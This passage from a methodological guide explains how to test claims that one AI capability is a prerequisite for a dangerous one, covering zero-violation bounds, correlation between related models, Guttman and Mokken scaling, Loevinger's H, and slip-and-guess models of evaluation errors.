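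Evaluators can save effort by filling only the gaps that matter. Once a model has passed the threat task, they should make sure it attempts every claimed precursor. If some results are still missing, they can report a range. For example, if ten models pass the threat task, and eight of them pass the precursor while two refuse to attempt it, the violation rate in the sample is between 0% and 20%. Evaluators should repeat runs that end for technical reasons, as McFadyen and colleagues did with every run in which a call to the model timed out. They should mark runs that use up their token budget as cut off at that budget.

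### How many informative models are enough

Suppose evaluators test n informative models and find no violations. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If it is v, and the models are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which this chance falls to 5%:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Informative models, no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
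|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if six informative models show no violation, more than a third of capable models could still lack the precursor. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of models tested, so it is the same for a panel of 300 models with six informative ones as for a panel of just those six.

Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three", which approximates the upper limit as 3/n for samples larger than 30. For 59 models, the rule gives 5.1%, which is almost exactly right. For six, it gives 50%, which is too high, so evaluators with few informative models should use the full formula.

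A Bayesian analysis combines the results with a prior estimate of the violation rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when there are no events to count, and that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers. For example, if ten models show no violations, a uniform prior gives an expected violation rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 4.5%. An evaluator who thought beforehand that the rate was about 5%, and gave this belief the weight of 20 models, would get an upper bound of 9.8% instead of 26%. Most of that improvement comes from the prior belief. Relying on it may be legitimate if the precursor is an unavoidable step of the threat task, but the evaluator should disclose this reliance and also report the bound without the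 prior.

### Why thirty models may count as ten

The formula assumes that each model is an independent draw, but many models are closely related. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns against treating different vendors as independent, because they train on overlapping public text and often start from the same base models or train on those models' outputs (distillation). If a base model never learned the precursor, five models built on it may all lack it. If it did learn the precursor, all five may pass, and evaluators will have counted one piece of evidence five times.

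Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If n models fall into families of m, and the correlation between members of a family is ρ, the effective number of models is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 30 informative models come from six families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 30 models then provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 9.5% to 26%. If the members of each family were identical, the 30 would be equivalent to six independent models, and the bound would be 39%.

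Using the effective number in the zero-violation formula gives only an approximate bound. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together, and the same is true of violations. If each family has an even chance of being five copies of one model or five independent models, the correlation within families is again 0.5, but the exact bound is 17%, while the approximation gives 26%. Evaluators who don't know how their models depend on one another can at least report the bound for one model per family, which is 39% here.

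Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that dependence between models extends well beyond model families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated relationship gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Evaluators should therefore look for related models in the response matrix rather than rely on company names.

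The dependence appears to be strongest among the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation on one dataset was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Adding small models to the larger ones raised the effective number of judges, but evaluators of a prerequisite claim can't do this, since small models rarely pass the threat task. Correlations are also high on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.64 to 0.67 among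 15 small models estimating quantities, on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions.

These figures probably overstate the problem for prerequisite tests. They come from comparing errors across many questions, some of them hard for every model, and shared difficulty makes errors coincide even between unrelated models. In a test of one pair of tasks, difficulty is fixed and the violation rate already includes its effect. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that shared difficulty accounted for most of the association between models' errors in a study of cooperative play. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the error correlation among the larger models hardly changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. They measured difficulty by the errors of small models, so they may have missed kinds of difficulty that appear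 only in larger models' errors.

In Chen's data on 15 models, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. If all of the correlation between families came from shared difficulty, a correlation of only about 0.13 would be left within families. The 30 models in the example would then count as about 20 independent ones, and the upper bound on the violation rate would be 14%. If none of it came from shared difficulty, the 30 models would count as about two, and the upper bound would be 77%. The assumed correlation of 0.5 within families and none between them gives a figure inside this range. But all of these are correlations of errors on single questions, and violations, which involve two tasks, could be more or less correlated.

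### Training checkpoints as extra respondents

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. A developer with only a few finished models could test dozens of checkpoints, and some may pass a task that others fail. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed "Cooling Tower".

Adding checkpoints from the same training run does little to raise the effective number of models. Chen found a correlation of 0.8 between the errors of repeated samples from one model. If the errors of 50 checkpoints were that strongly correlated, the checkpoints would count as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. Even separate training runs may add little. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed, and adding the second to their panel raised the effective number of judges by 0.11.

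Checkpoints can show the order in which a model learns tasks within one training run. If the threat task appears before the precursor, the developer has a counterexample from their own model family, which may matter more to their safety case than a violation by someone else's model. If the precursor appears first, this only weakly supports the hierarchy, because easier tasks usually come first whether or not the harder ones depend on them. Later versions can also lose skills. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A model could therefore learn the precursor, use it to learn the threat task, and then lose the precursor while keeping the threat task. Evaluators should test the final version on both tasks even if an earlier checkpoint passed them.

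## Counting violations: Guttman scaling and scalability coefficients

Once evaluators have a response matrix, they can count the violations of the order they wrote down. A low count doesn't by itself support the order, because two unrelated tasks also produce few violations if few models pass the harder one or few fail the easier one. Social scientists faced this problem in the 1940s, when they wanted to know whether survey questions formed an ordered series. Their statistics also work for AI models, but the accompanying rules of thumb suit surveys better than safety arguments.

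### Guttman's perfect scale

The sociologist Louis Guttman described the ideal case in 1944. Suppose a survey asks people whether they would accept immigrants as residents of their country, their town and their street. If everyone who says yes to one question also says yes to those before it, we can work out each person's answers from their number of yeses. Someone with two yeses must have accepted immigrants in their country and town, but not in their street.

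In a perfect Guttman scale of tasks, a model's total score determines which tasks it passed. Such a scale is the chain from knowledge space theory. Ten tasks have 1,024 possible patterns of passes, but a perfect scale allows only 11, one for each score from 0 to 10. Koopman (2022), in *Nonparametric Item Response Theory for Multilevel Test Data*, defines a *Guttman error* as passing a harder item while failing an easier one. When the easier item is a claimed precursor of the harder one, a Guttman error is a violation.

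Real data rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman measured how close they came. His *coefficient of reproducibility* is the share of responses that the total scores predict correctly:

reproducibility = 1 − errors / total responses

By convention, a scale is acceptable if this reaches 0.90, a benchmark that dates from Guttman's work of 1950.

Suppose 20 models attempt a precursor task and a hard task. Fourteen pass the precursor and six pass the hard task. One of those six fails the precursor, which counts as a violation.

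| | Passes the hard task | Fails the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the precursor** | 5 | 9 |
| **Fails the precursor** | 1 | 5 |

A model with a score of one should have passed the precursor and failed the hard task. The violating model did the reverse, so both of its results count as errors. With two errors in 40 responses, reproducibility is 0.95.

Others count errors differently. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, notes that Guttman arranged the rows to minimize errors, while some statistical software treats all respondents with the same score alike. If evaluators placed the violating model among those that fail both tasks, only one of its results would count as an error, and reproducibility would rise to 0.975. A reported coefficient therefore needs a note on how the evaluators counted errors.

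### Why unrelated tasks also clear the bar

Six of the 20 models, or 30%, fail the precursor. If the tasks were unrelated, we would expect about 30% of the six informative models to fail it, or 1.8 violations. Each violation counts as two errors, so reproducibility would be 1 − 3.6/40, or 0.91. The observed 0.95 is only slightly higher than expected from unrelated tasks, and both values are above the threshold.

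In this panel, the coefficient reaches 0.90 with two violations or fewer. Only six models could have produced a violation, so a third of them could lack the precursor and the hierarchy would still count as acceptable. Unrelated tasks would meet this threshold 77% of the time. The threshold is so easy to meet because the coefficient divides by all 40 responses, not just those from the six models.

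*Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) proposed two ways to estimate the reproducibility expected by chance. One assumes that the items are independent, as in the calculation above. The other also accounts for how many items each respondent passes, which matters because some respondents are better at everything. With only two tasks, evaluators can't get a chance baseline by holding both the models' scores and the tasks' pass counts fixed, because those totals determine the number of violations exactly.

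The encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale* reports that survey researchers also changed, dropped or added items until the total score reproduced over 90% of the responses. This made the threshold easier to meet. Evaluators who dropped every precursor that produced violations would likewise be deriving their order from the data.

### Loevinger's H

In 1947 the psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a coefficient with the comparison built in. The *scalability coefficient* H is

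H = 1 − observed violations / expected violations,

where the expected number is the number of models that fail the precursor, times the number that pass the hard task, divided by the number of models. For the 20 models this is 6 × 6 / 20 = 1.8, so H = 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44. H is 1 if there are no violations, 0 if there are as many as unrelated tasks would produce, and negative if there are more.

H can also be read as a comparison of two rates. The informative models fail the precursor 17% of the time, which is 44% lower than the whole panel's failure rate of 30%.

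Menzel's *coefficient of scalability*, from 1953, has almost the same name but divides the errors by the largest number possible instead of the number expected. Menzel suggested a threshold between 0.60 and 0.65. Linacre quotes a linguistics forum where someone applied a threshold of 0.60 to the version based on expected errors. For the one violation, dividing by the six that were possible instead of the 1.8 expected would raise the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.83.

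### Mokken's probabilistic version

The Dutch political scientist Rob Mokken replaced Guttman's perfect scale with a probabilistic one in 1971. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017), in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, list the three assumptions of his basic model:

- All the items measure a single ability.
- The chance of passing an item never falls as ability rises.
- Among respondents of equal ability, the result on one item carries no information about the result on another.

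If these hold, H cannot be negative. By Mokken's rules of thumb, a scale is weak if H is between 0.3 and 0.4, medium if it is between 0.4 and 0.5, and strong if it is 0.5 or above. Below 0.3, the items don't form a usable scale. The 20 models would therefore give a medium scale.

These labels describe how well a total score ranks respondents, which requires much less than an inability argument does. If half of a panel fails the precursor, an H of 0.5 is labelled "strong" even though a quarter of the models that can do the hard task fail the precursor. In the panel of 20, where 30% fail the precursor, H would have to reach 0.97 to bring the violation rate down to 1%.

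A high H does not show that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. Mokken's second, stricter statistical model assumes this shared order, and Sijtsma and van der Ark say researchers often confuse it with his first. Of the 91 recent articles they reviewed that used Mokken's methods, 97% reported scalability coefficients, but only 22% checked the order of the items.

Passing that check would still not establish a precursor. If a model has an 80% chance of passing the easier task and an independent 50% chance of passing the harder one, it will pass the harder task and fail the easier one 10% of the time. Every model could behave this way without changing the order of difficulty. A real precursor would normally violate Mokken's third assumption, because among equally able models, those that passed the harder task would be certain to pass the precursor too. A good fit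 to Mokken's model is therefore not evidence of a prerequisite.

### How often chance would do as well

H does not depend on the size of the panel, so evaluators need a separate calculation to find out whether the result could be luck. They can keep the pass counts fixed and assign the six passes on the hard task at random among the 20 models, which can be done in C(20, 6) = 38,760 ways. In 3,003 of them, all six passes go to models that passed the precursor, and in 12,012, exactly one goes to a model that failed it. One violation or fewer would therefore occur by chance (3,003 + 12,012) / 38,760 = 39% of the time.

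In a panel of 100 models with the same proportions, 70 would pass the precursor and 30 the hard task, with five violations. H would again be 0.44, but unrelated tasks would produce five or fewer violations only 4.5% of the time.

Suppose that 18 of the 20 models pass the precursor, six pass the hard task, and there are no violations. H is then 1, its maximum. But only two models failed the precursor, and if the tasks were unrelated, there would still be a 48% chance that neither of them passed the hard task.

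| | 14 pass the precursor, 1 violation | 18 pass the precursor, 0 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Average reproducibility for unrelated tasks | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Lowest reproducibility possible | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Expected violations | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| H | 0.44 | 1 |
| Chance of so few violations if unrelated | 39% | 48% |
| 95% upper bound on the violation rate | 58% | 39% |

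Although the second panel has better coefficients, it provides weaker evidence of a link. Its reproducibility could not have fallen below the 0.90 threshold whatever the models did, because even two violations would have left it at exactly 0.90.

Evaluators can run this calculation before they test anything on the hard task, using a guess at how many models will pass. With 14 passes on the precursor and six on the hard task, even zero violations would occur by chance 8% of the time, so no result could meet the usual 5% standard. With ten passes on the precursor, zero violations would occur by chance only 0.5% of the time. A precursor that about half the panel fails therefore gives a much stronger test.

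### Putting an interval around the result

The last row of the table gives the highest violation rate that the data cannot exclude in each panel. With six informative models, this bound is 39% if there are no violations, as found earlier, and 58% if there is one. In both panels the bound is higher than the share of all models that fail the precursor (30% and 10%), so the informative models may be no more likely to have the precursor than the others.

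H also needs a confidence interval. Sijtsma and van der Ark analysed 541 heart patients' answers to a personality questionnaire and found an H of 0.52 for seven questions on social inhibition. The standard error was only 0.02, but they called the scale medium rather than strong because the true value could have been below 0.5, the cutoff for a strong scale.

For the 20 models with one violation, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.46 and a 95% interval from −0.45 to 1.34, although H can't exceed 1. Koopman explains that estimates of H have a skewed distribution near this limit, which can bias ordinary intervals, and provides a transformation that keeps them in range. Calculating the interval for log(1 − H) and converting it back gives −1.8 to 0.89. This is only approximate with so few models, but the interval includes both a relationship worse than chance and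 a very strong scale. When there are no violations, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that six informative models leave no uncertainty. Evaluators should then report the exact bound on the violation rate instead.

As Koopman warns, intervals like these are too narrow when respondents are clustered, as related models are.

### Weak models raise H

Weak models inflate H, just as they inflate Gagné's index. If the evaluators add 20 models that fail both tasks, 26 of 40 models fail the precursor and the expected number of violations rises from 1.8 to 3.9. H rises from 0.44 to 0.74, which changes the scale from medium to strong. The probability of so few violations if the tasks were unrelated falls from 39% to 1.4%, so the result becomes statistically significant even though the informative models are still the same six.

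Adding 20 strong models that pass both tasks would also raise H to 0.74. This would be evidence for the hierarchy, since only one of 26 informative models would violate it. H is the same in both cases, so evaluators should always report the violation rate among informative models alongside it.

The 1.4% probability is correct, but it shows only that the two tasks are related, which is expected when some models are much better than others at almost everything. Linacre found a similar problem in simulated data where success depended only on the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty, so that no item was a precursor of another. Reproducibility and H both depended on how widely the respondents' abilities varied, and the conventional benchmarks for these coefficients implied a wide spread. He concluded that the coefficients are of little use for judging data quality.

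Evaluators can reduce this effect by comparing the informative models with models of similar general ability, judged by their results on other tasks. If they instead removed the five models in the original panel that failed both tasks, H would fall to −1.5, because the violating model would be the only one left that fails the precursor.

### From pairs to several tasks

H for a set of tasks is computed from the ratio of observed to expected violations, each summed over all pairs of tasks. This suits a chain, where every pair is ordered, but for a partial order the sums should include only the pairs the hierarchy claims are ordered. Standard software assumes a single scale, so it will include the other pairs too.

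The simulated break-in shows how much this can matter. Here the precursor in the first panel is exploiting a software flaw (b), and the hard task is the full attack (d). The hypothesis is that d requires both b and logging in with a leaked password (c), with no order between b and c. Ten of the 20 models can do c, and all ten can also do b. Six models complete the full attack, but two of them fail c, contrary to the hypothesis.

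| Pair | Observed violations | Expected violations | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| d needs b | 1 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| d needs c | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| c needs b (not claimed) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

For the two claimed pairs together, H is 1 − 3/4.8, or 0.38, which indicates a weak scale. Including the third pair, which the safety argument doesn't use, raises H to 1 − 3/7.8, or 0.62, which indicates a strong scale.

The overall H can also be high enough for a scale when some pairs of questions have negative coefficients. In Sijtsma and van der Ark's example, the full 14-question personality questionnaire had an H of 0.36, enough for a weak scale. They rejected it as a scale because two pairs had negative coefficients, and Mokken's definition requires every pair's coefficient to be positive.

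When the argument concerns a single hard task, evaluators can handle several precursors more simply by replacing them with one column that records whether a model meets the whole requirement. For "d needs b and c", ten models meet the requirement, but two of the six that complete the attack do not, which gives two violations. Three would be expected by chance, so H is 0.33, and unrelated tasks would produce two or fewer violations 31% of the time. For "d needs b or c", 14 models meet the requirement and there is one violation, as in the original example. The method works for any combination of alternative routes, and it counts each violating model once, even if that model breaks several links.

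Survey software usually orders items by how many respondents pass them, but evaluators testing a prerequisite claim have to keep the order they wrote down. Suppose six models pass the claimed precursor, 14 pass the hard task, and all six are among the 14. Software that sorts by pass rate will treat the hard task as the easier one and report an H of 1, even though eight of the 14 informative models violate the claimed order by passing the hard task without the precursor.

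The other convention is to treat respondents whose answers contain unusually many Guttman errors as outliers. Sijtsma and van der Ark advise repeating the analysis without them, and consider it justified to remove a few if they greatly affect the result. That makes sense for a questionnaire that has to work for most people. But in a safety argument, the developer needs to know about any model that can carry out the attack without the usual skills, so evaluators should keep such a model in the count unless they find a fault in the data.

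### Few models and many test items

Benchmarks typically have hundreds or thousands of questions but results from far fewer models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) introduces a coefficient designed for such data. They designed it to find faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key, not to test prerequisites.

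Their *signed isotonic R²* is calculated for each pair of items. It uses the rule that best predicts the score on one item from the score on the other, among rules where a higher score never lowers the prediction. R² is the share of the variation that this rule explains, with a minus sign if models that do better on one item tend to do worse on the other. An item's overall fit is the average of its values over all its pairs, and reviewers begin with the items that fit worst.

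Hardy and colleagues tested the method on three AI benchmarks and two tests taken by people, each with a list of items already known to be faulty. They measured how often a randomly chosen faulty item ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%. The new coefficient scored 91% on a mathematics benchmark called HS Math, 87% on GSM8K and 86% on five subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An ordinary correlation between items scored within two percentage points of it on all three, so the gain on the full data was small.

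They then imitated a small panel by drawing 20 random samples of 50 respondents and 200 items from each benchmark. Among more than 100 statistics, the signed isotonic R² had the best average rank, at 12.7, compared with 35.3 for Loevinger's H. H did equally well on MMLU but worse on the two mathematics benchmarks. In a third experiment, with 5,600 samples of 8 to 512 items, the new coefficient ranked first overall among the measures based on pairs.

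This success doesn't make it a better test of a precursor. For pass and fail data, the coefficient is just the squared correlation between the two tasks, with a sign attached. If a models pass both tasks, b pass only the precursor, c pass only the hard task and d fail both, its size is

(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

The signed isotonic R² for the first panel of 20 models is 0.04. If all six informative models had passed the precursor, H would have been 1, but the signed isotonic R² would still have been only 0.18. It reaches 1 only when the same models pass both tasks. Models that pass the precursor and fail the hard task lower it, although their results are compatible with the claim, so a low value is not evidence against a precursor. The coefficient also gets much of its stability from averaging over many items, but a claim about one proxy task and one threat task involves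 only one pair.

A scalability coefficient is more useful for checking the questions inside a proxy test before anyone counts violations, since a faulty question can make a capable model appear to lack the precursor. Truong and colleagues used a related statistic for this, and up to 84% of the questions their method flagged were faulty. But Hardy and colleagues warn that their coefficient may flag too many items when a test measures several distinct abilities. If several strong models fail a sound question, they may be able to manage without the skill it tests. Evaluators should reread the flagged questions and keep the sound ones, even if removing them would make the hierarchy fit better.

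## Separating chance errors from real violations

A violation in the response matrix can occur by chance. The model may have the prerequisite skill but slip on the easy task, or it may lack the hard skill but guess the right answer. Neither case shows that a model can have the hard skill without the prerequisite.

Slips can produce apparent violations even in models that can do both tasks. Suppose a model passes the precursor on 90% of attempts and the hard task on 50%. If evaluators run each task once and the runs are independent, the model will fail the precursor and pass the hard task 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time. In a panel of 20 such models, at least one violation would appear 64% of the time. Among the models that passed the hard task, the expected violation rate would be 10%, the same as the slip rate on the precursor.

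Guessing matters most for weak models. Suppose the hard task is a question with four options, while the precursor requires a written answer that models can't guess. Out of ten models with neither skill, an average of 2.5 would pass the hard task by guessing, and each pass would count as a violation. If the panel also contained ten models that had both skills and never slipped, about 12.5 models would pass the hard task and appear informative, and 2.5 of them, or 20%, would count as violations.

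Errors can also hide violations. Suppose a model can't do the precursor but can do the hard task, though it succeeds only half the time. If it has a 25% chance of guessing the precursor correctly, the violation will appear in only 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of paired attempts. Evaluators therefore can't correct the count just by discarding some violations as accidents.

### The basic local independence model

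In 1988 Falmagne and Doignon proposed a version of knowledge space theory that allows for both kinds of error, the *basic local independence model*. Stefanutti and Robusto (2009), in *Recovering a Probabilistic Knowledge Structure by Constraining Its Parameter Space*, set out its three kinds of parameter:

- π(K), the probability that a respondent is in knowledge state K, meaning that K is the set of tasks it has mastered
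- s(q), the *careless-error rate* or slip rate, which is the chance of failing task q despite having mastered it
- g(q), the *lucky-guess rate*, which is the chance of passing task q without having mastered it

"Local independence" means that once we know a respondent's state, its errors on different tasks are independent. The probability of a set of results r in state K, written P(r | K), is therefore a product with one factor for each task:

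| | Passes task q | Fails task q |
|---|---|---|
| **Task q is in state K** | 1 − s(q) | s(q) |
| **Task q is not in state K** | g(q) | 1 − g(q) |

We don't observe the state, so we add up the possibilities:

P(r) = Σ π(K) × P(r | K),

where the sum runs over every state the hypothesis allows. The likelihood of the whole response matrix is the product of P(r) over all the AI models tested. Software finds the parameters that maximise it by alternating between two steps. It uses the current rates to calculate how probable each state is for each AI model, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the rates.

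For a precursor a and a hard task d, the hierarchy allows the states ∅, {a} and {a,d}. The probability of observing a violation is then

π(∅) × (1 − g(a)) × g(d) + π({a}) × s(a) × g(d) + π({a,d}) × s(a) × (1 − s(d)).

The two examples above correspond to the last and first terms. Suppose 30% of models have neither skill, 40% have only the precursor and 30% have both. Let the slip rate be 10% on both tasks and the guess rate 25% on the hard task only. The three terms are then 0.075, 0.010 and 0.027, so a panel of 20 models would show 2.2 violations on average, even though no model is in the forbidden state {d}. Each violation would have a 67% chance of coming from a model that had neither skill and guessed, and a 24% chance of coming from one that had both and slipped.

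### Proctor's scale and its successors

Proctor (1970), in *A probabilistic formulation and statistical analysis of guttman scaling*, had already applied this idea to Guttman scales. He assumed that every respondent truly belongs to one of the scale's patterns and that any other observed pattern results from errors. Braaten (2009), in *An Empirical Investigation of Unscalable Components in Scaling Models*, describes a 1976 version in which C. Mitchell Dayton and George Macready separated "intrusion" errors (passes where the true pattern has a fail) from "omission" errors (the reverse). Their version reduces to Proctor's if the two error rates are equal.

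| Version | Allowed states | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Guttman | A chain | None |
| Proctor (1970) | A chain | One for all tasks |
| Dayton and Macready (1976) | A chain | One slip rate and one guess rate for all tasks |
| Basic local independence model | Any knowledge structure | A slip rate and a guess rate for each task |

In the chain a, b, c, d from the simulated break-in, the results of a model that passes only b and c differ from the state {a,b,c} on one task and from each of the other four states on two or three. If the error rate is 5% and all five states are equally common, Proctor's version gives an 86% chance that the model is in {a,b,c} and failed a by chance.

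This conclusion depends on the assumption that every model follows the chain's order. In 1975 Leo Goodman dropped that assumption and added a class of "intrinsically unscalable" respondents, who follow no order. Dayton and Macready combined this class with error rates in 1980. In a safety argument, evaluators should look closely at any model that probably belongs to this class, because it may be doing the hard task in an unusual way.

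### Why single attempts cannot settle the question

In the first example of 100 models, 18 passed both tasks, 42 passed only the precursor, 2 passed only the threat task and 38 failed both. One explanation is that no model made an error and two models can do the threat task without the precursor. Another is that every model that can do the threat task can also do the precursor, but models that can do the precursor still fail it by chance 10% of the time. In that case, 20 models would have both skills, about 47 only the precursor and about 33 neither, and the expected results would be the same 18, 42, 2 and 38.

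Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Testing more models once each wouldn't help. Two tasks give four possible results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers, but the hierarchy with errors has six unknowns: two state probabilities, two slip rates and two guess rates.

### Measuring the error rates by repetition

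Evaluators can get the missing information by rerunning the task. This is hard with people, because they remember the question. Doignon and Falmagne describe a study that estimated careless-error rates from assessments in which the same problem appeared twice by chance and the student solved it at least once. An AI model can start each attempt fresh if evaluators clear its memory and reset the test environment.

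Repeated attempts quickly separate slips from missing skills. Suppose models that have the precursor skill succeed on 90% of attempts, and models that lack it guess correctly on 25%. A single failure is then 7.5 times as likely from a model that lacks the skill (0.75 against 0.10), and three successes in ten attempts are about 29,000 times as likely.

Estimating the slip rate itself takes more attempts. If a model fails two of 20 attempts, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With ten failures in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 5% to 18%.

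Evaluators should repeat both tasks for every model that might be informative, including models that narrowly failed the hard task. Repeating only the runs that produced violations can only lower the violation count, because models that failed the precursor by mistake get another chance to pass it, while models that passed it by luck are never retested. When evaluators retest a model because of a violation, they should judge it by the new attempts alone, since they selected the first result for being unusual.

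The developer has to use the same mastery rule as the evaluators. If the evaluators retest models that fail the precursor, the developer also has to give its own model the same number of attempts at the proxy task.

Repeating a task also shows when its failures are hard to classify as "slips". If a model completes a long attack half the time, its failures may not be careless errors, and Stefanutti and Robusto consider error rates of 50% or more difficult to interpret. In such cases evaluators should report the success rates and apply the mastery rule they fixed in advance.

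Studies of language models don't always separate chance errors from missing knowledge. Cui and colleagues treated the questions a model answered correctly as its knowledge state, with no allowance for slips or guesses. They mention both as reasons students might appear to break the order of school mathematics, but suggest that models' violations probably reflect pattern matching. But they ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6, which lets answers vary between runs, so some of those violations may have been slips too.

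### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Some errors recur on every attempt. If a model misreads an ambiguous instruction the same way each time, it will fail all 20 of 20 attempts and seem to lack the skill. A wrong answer key, a broken tool or a consistent refusal has the same effect. Models can also pass consistently without the skill, for example because they have memorised the answer or always choose option B.

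Evaluators can reduce this problem by varying the task. Suppose a model has the precursor but consistently misreads one prompt in ten. If evaluators repeat a single prompt 20 times, they have a 10% chance of choosing one it misreads and recording 20 failures. If they use 20 different prompts, they will see two failures on average. For multiple-choice questions, they should also shuffle the options. Varying the prompt won't fix a fault that all the versions share, such as a tool the model can't operate, so evaluators still need to read the transcripts.

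Errors can also be linked across tasks. If a model attempts the precursor and the hard task in the same run, a crash may cause it to fail both. In the 90% and 50% example, the chance of a violation would be zero if every precursor failure coincided with a failure on the hard task, and 10% if none did. Separate runs make independence more plausible. If errors are still linked, *Estimation of careless error and lucky guess probabilities* describes a more general version of the basic local independence model, borrowed from research on medical diagnostic tests, that allows results to depend on one another within a knowledge state.

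### Comparing versions with and without the forbidden state

Once evaluators know something about the error rates, they can fit two versions of the statistical model. The restricted version sets π({d}) to zero, so that every violation must be an error. The open version lets π({d}) take any value from zero upwards, which adds a fourth term to the probability of a violation:

π({d}) × (1 − g(a)) × (1 − s(d)).

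The open version always fits at least as well. The *likelihood ratio statistic*, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, measures how much better it fits.

Suppose 20 models pass the hard task and two of them fail the precursor on a single attempt. Neither task can be passed by guessing, and the slip rate on the precursor, measured over repeated attempts, is 2%. The version that allows some models to lack the precursor fits best if 8.2% of the 20 lack it, and the likelihood-ratio statistic is 3.37.

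Researchers usually compare such a statistic with a chi-squared distribution, which gives a 5% threshold of 3.84. Ma and Xu (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, explain why this is wrong here. If the hierarchy is true, π({d}) is zero, the lowest value a probability can take. In about half of large samples, the open version then fits no better than the hierarchy, and the statistic is zero. For a single precursor claim, this lowers the 5% threshold to 2.71, and the example would count against the hierarchy with a p-value of 3.3%.

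But the corrected threshold can be unreliable too. Ma and Xu found that it worked poorly with many test items or with error rates near zero, sometimes even with 10,000 respondents. Strong AI models on tasks with written answers often have error rates near zero. Ma and Xu therefore recommend a *parametric bootstrap*:

1. Fit both versions to the real data and calculate the statistic.
2. Use the fitted restricted version to simulate a new data set of the same size.
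3. Fit both versions to the simulated data and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

In the example, this amounts to asking how often 20 models that all have the precursor would slip at least twice. The answer depends heavily on the slip rate:

| Slip rate on the precursor | Chance of two or more slips among 20 models |
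|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 61% |

At a slip rate of 2%, the p-value is 6.0% rather than 3.3%, just above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the hierarchy. At a slip rate of 10%, the two violations would not be surprising.

In Ma and Xu's simulations, the parametric bootstrap rejected true hierarchies about 5% of the time in most settings, which is the intended rate, and nearly always rejected false ones. Resampling the original respondents almost never rejected either kind. Ma and Xu also tested a supposed chain of three language skills on 2,922 people who had taken an English exam. The parametric bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.041, while resampling gave 0.952. Ma and Xu conclude that the chain fails at the 5% level but holds at the 1% level. However, failing to reject the chain at the 1% level doesn't establish that it holds.

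This difference matters for a safety argument because the developer wants the restricted version to be true, and a test with little data will rarely reject it. With six informative models and no violations, the statistic is zero, but the upper bound on the violation rate is still 39%. Evaluators should therefore report that bound alongside the p-value.

Some hierarchies of skills can't be tested. In Ma and Xu's example, every test item that needs the second skill also needs the first, so people with only the second skill would answer exactly like people with neither. Suppose evaluators want to know whether exploiting software flaws requires the ability to scan a network, but every exploit exercise begins with a scan. A model that could exploit flaws but not scan would fail every exercise and wrongly appear harmless, even though an attacker could do the scan and leave the rest to the model.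 At least one exercise should therefore supply the scan results.

### When error rates absorb real violations

If evaluators let the software choose the error rates freely, it can attribute real violations to chance. In the example of 100 models, a slip rate of 10% accounted for both violations.

Stefanutti and Robusto showed that this can happen even with large data sets. They simulated 100 data sets at each of four noise levels, each with 1,000 respondents answering 20 items, using a structure with 200 knowledge states. They then fitted the true structure and two wrong ones to each data set. The true structure fitted best in 92 of the 100 data sets when the true error rates ranged up to 10%, but in only 31 when they ranged up to 100%, which is about what picking one of the three structures at random would give. With error rates of up to 50%, the three structures fitted about equally well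 on average, because the software had compensated by raising the error rates of the wrong ones.
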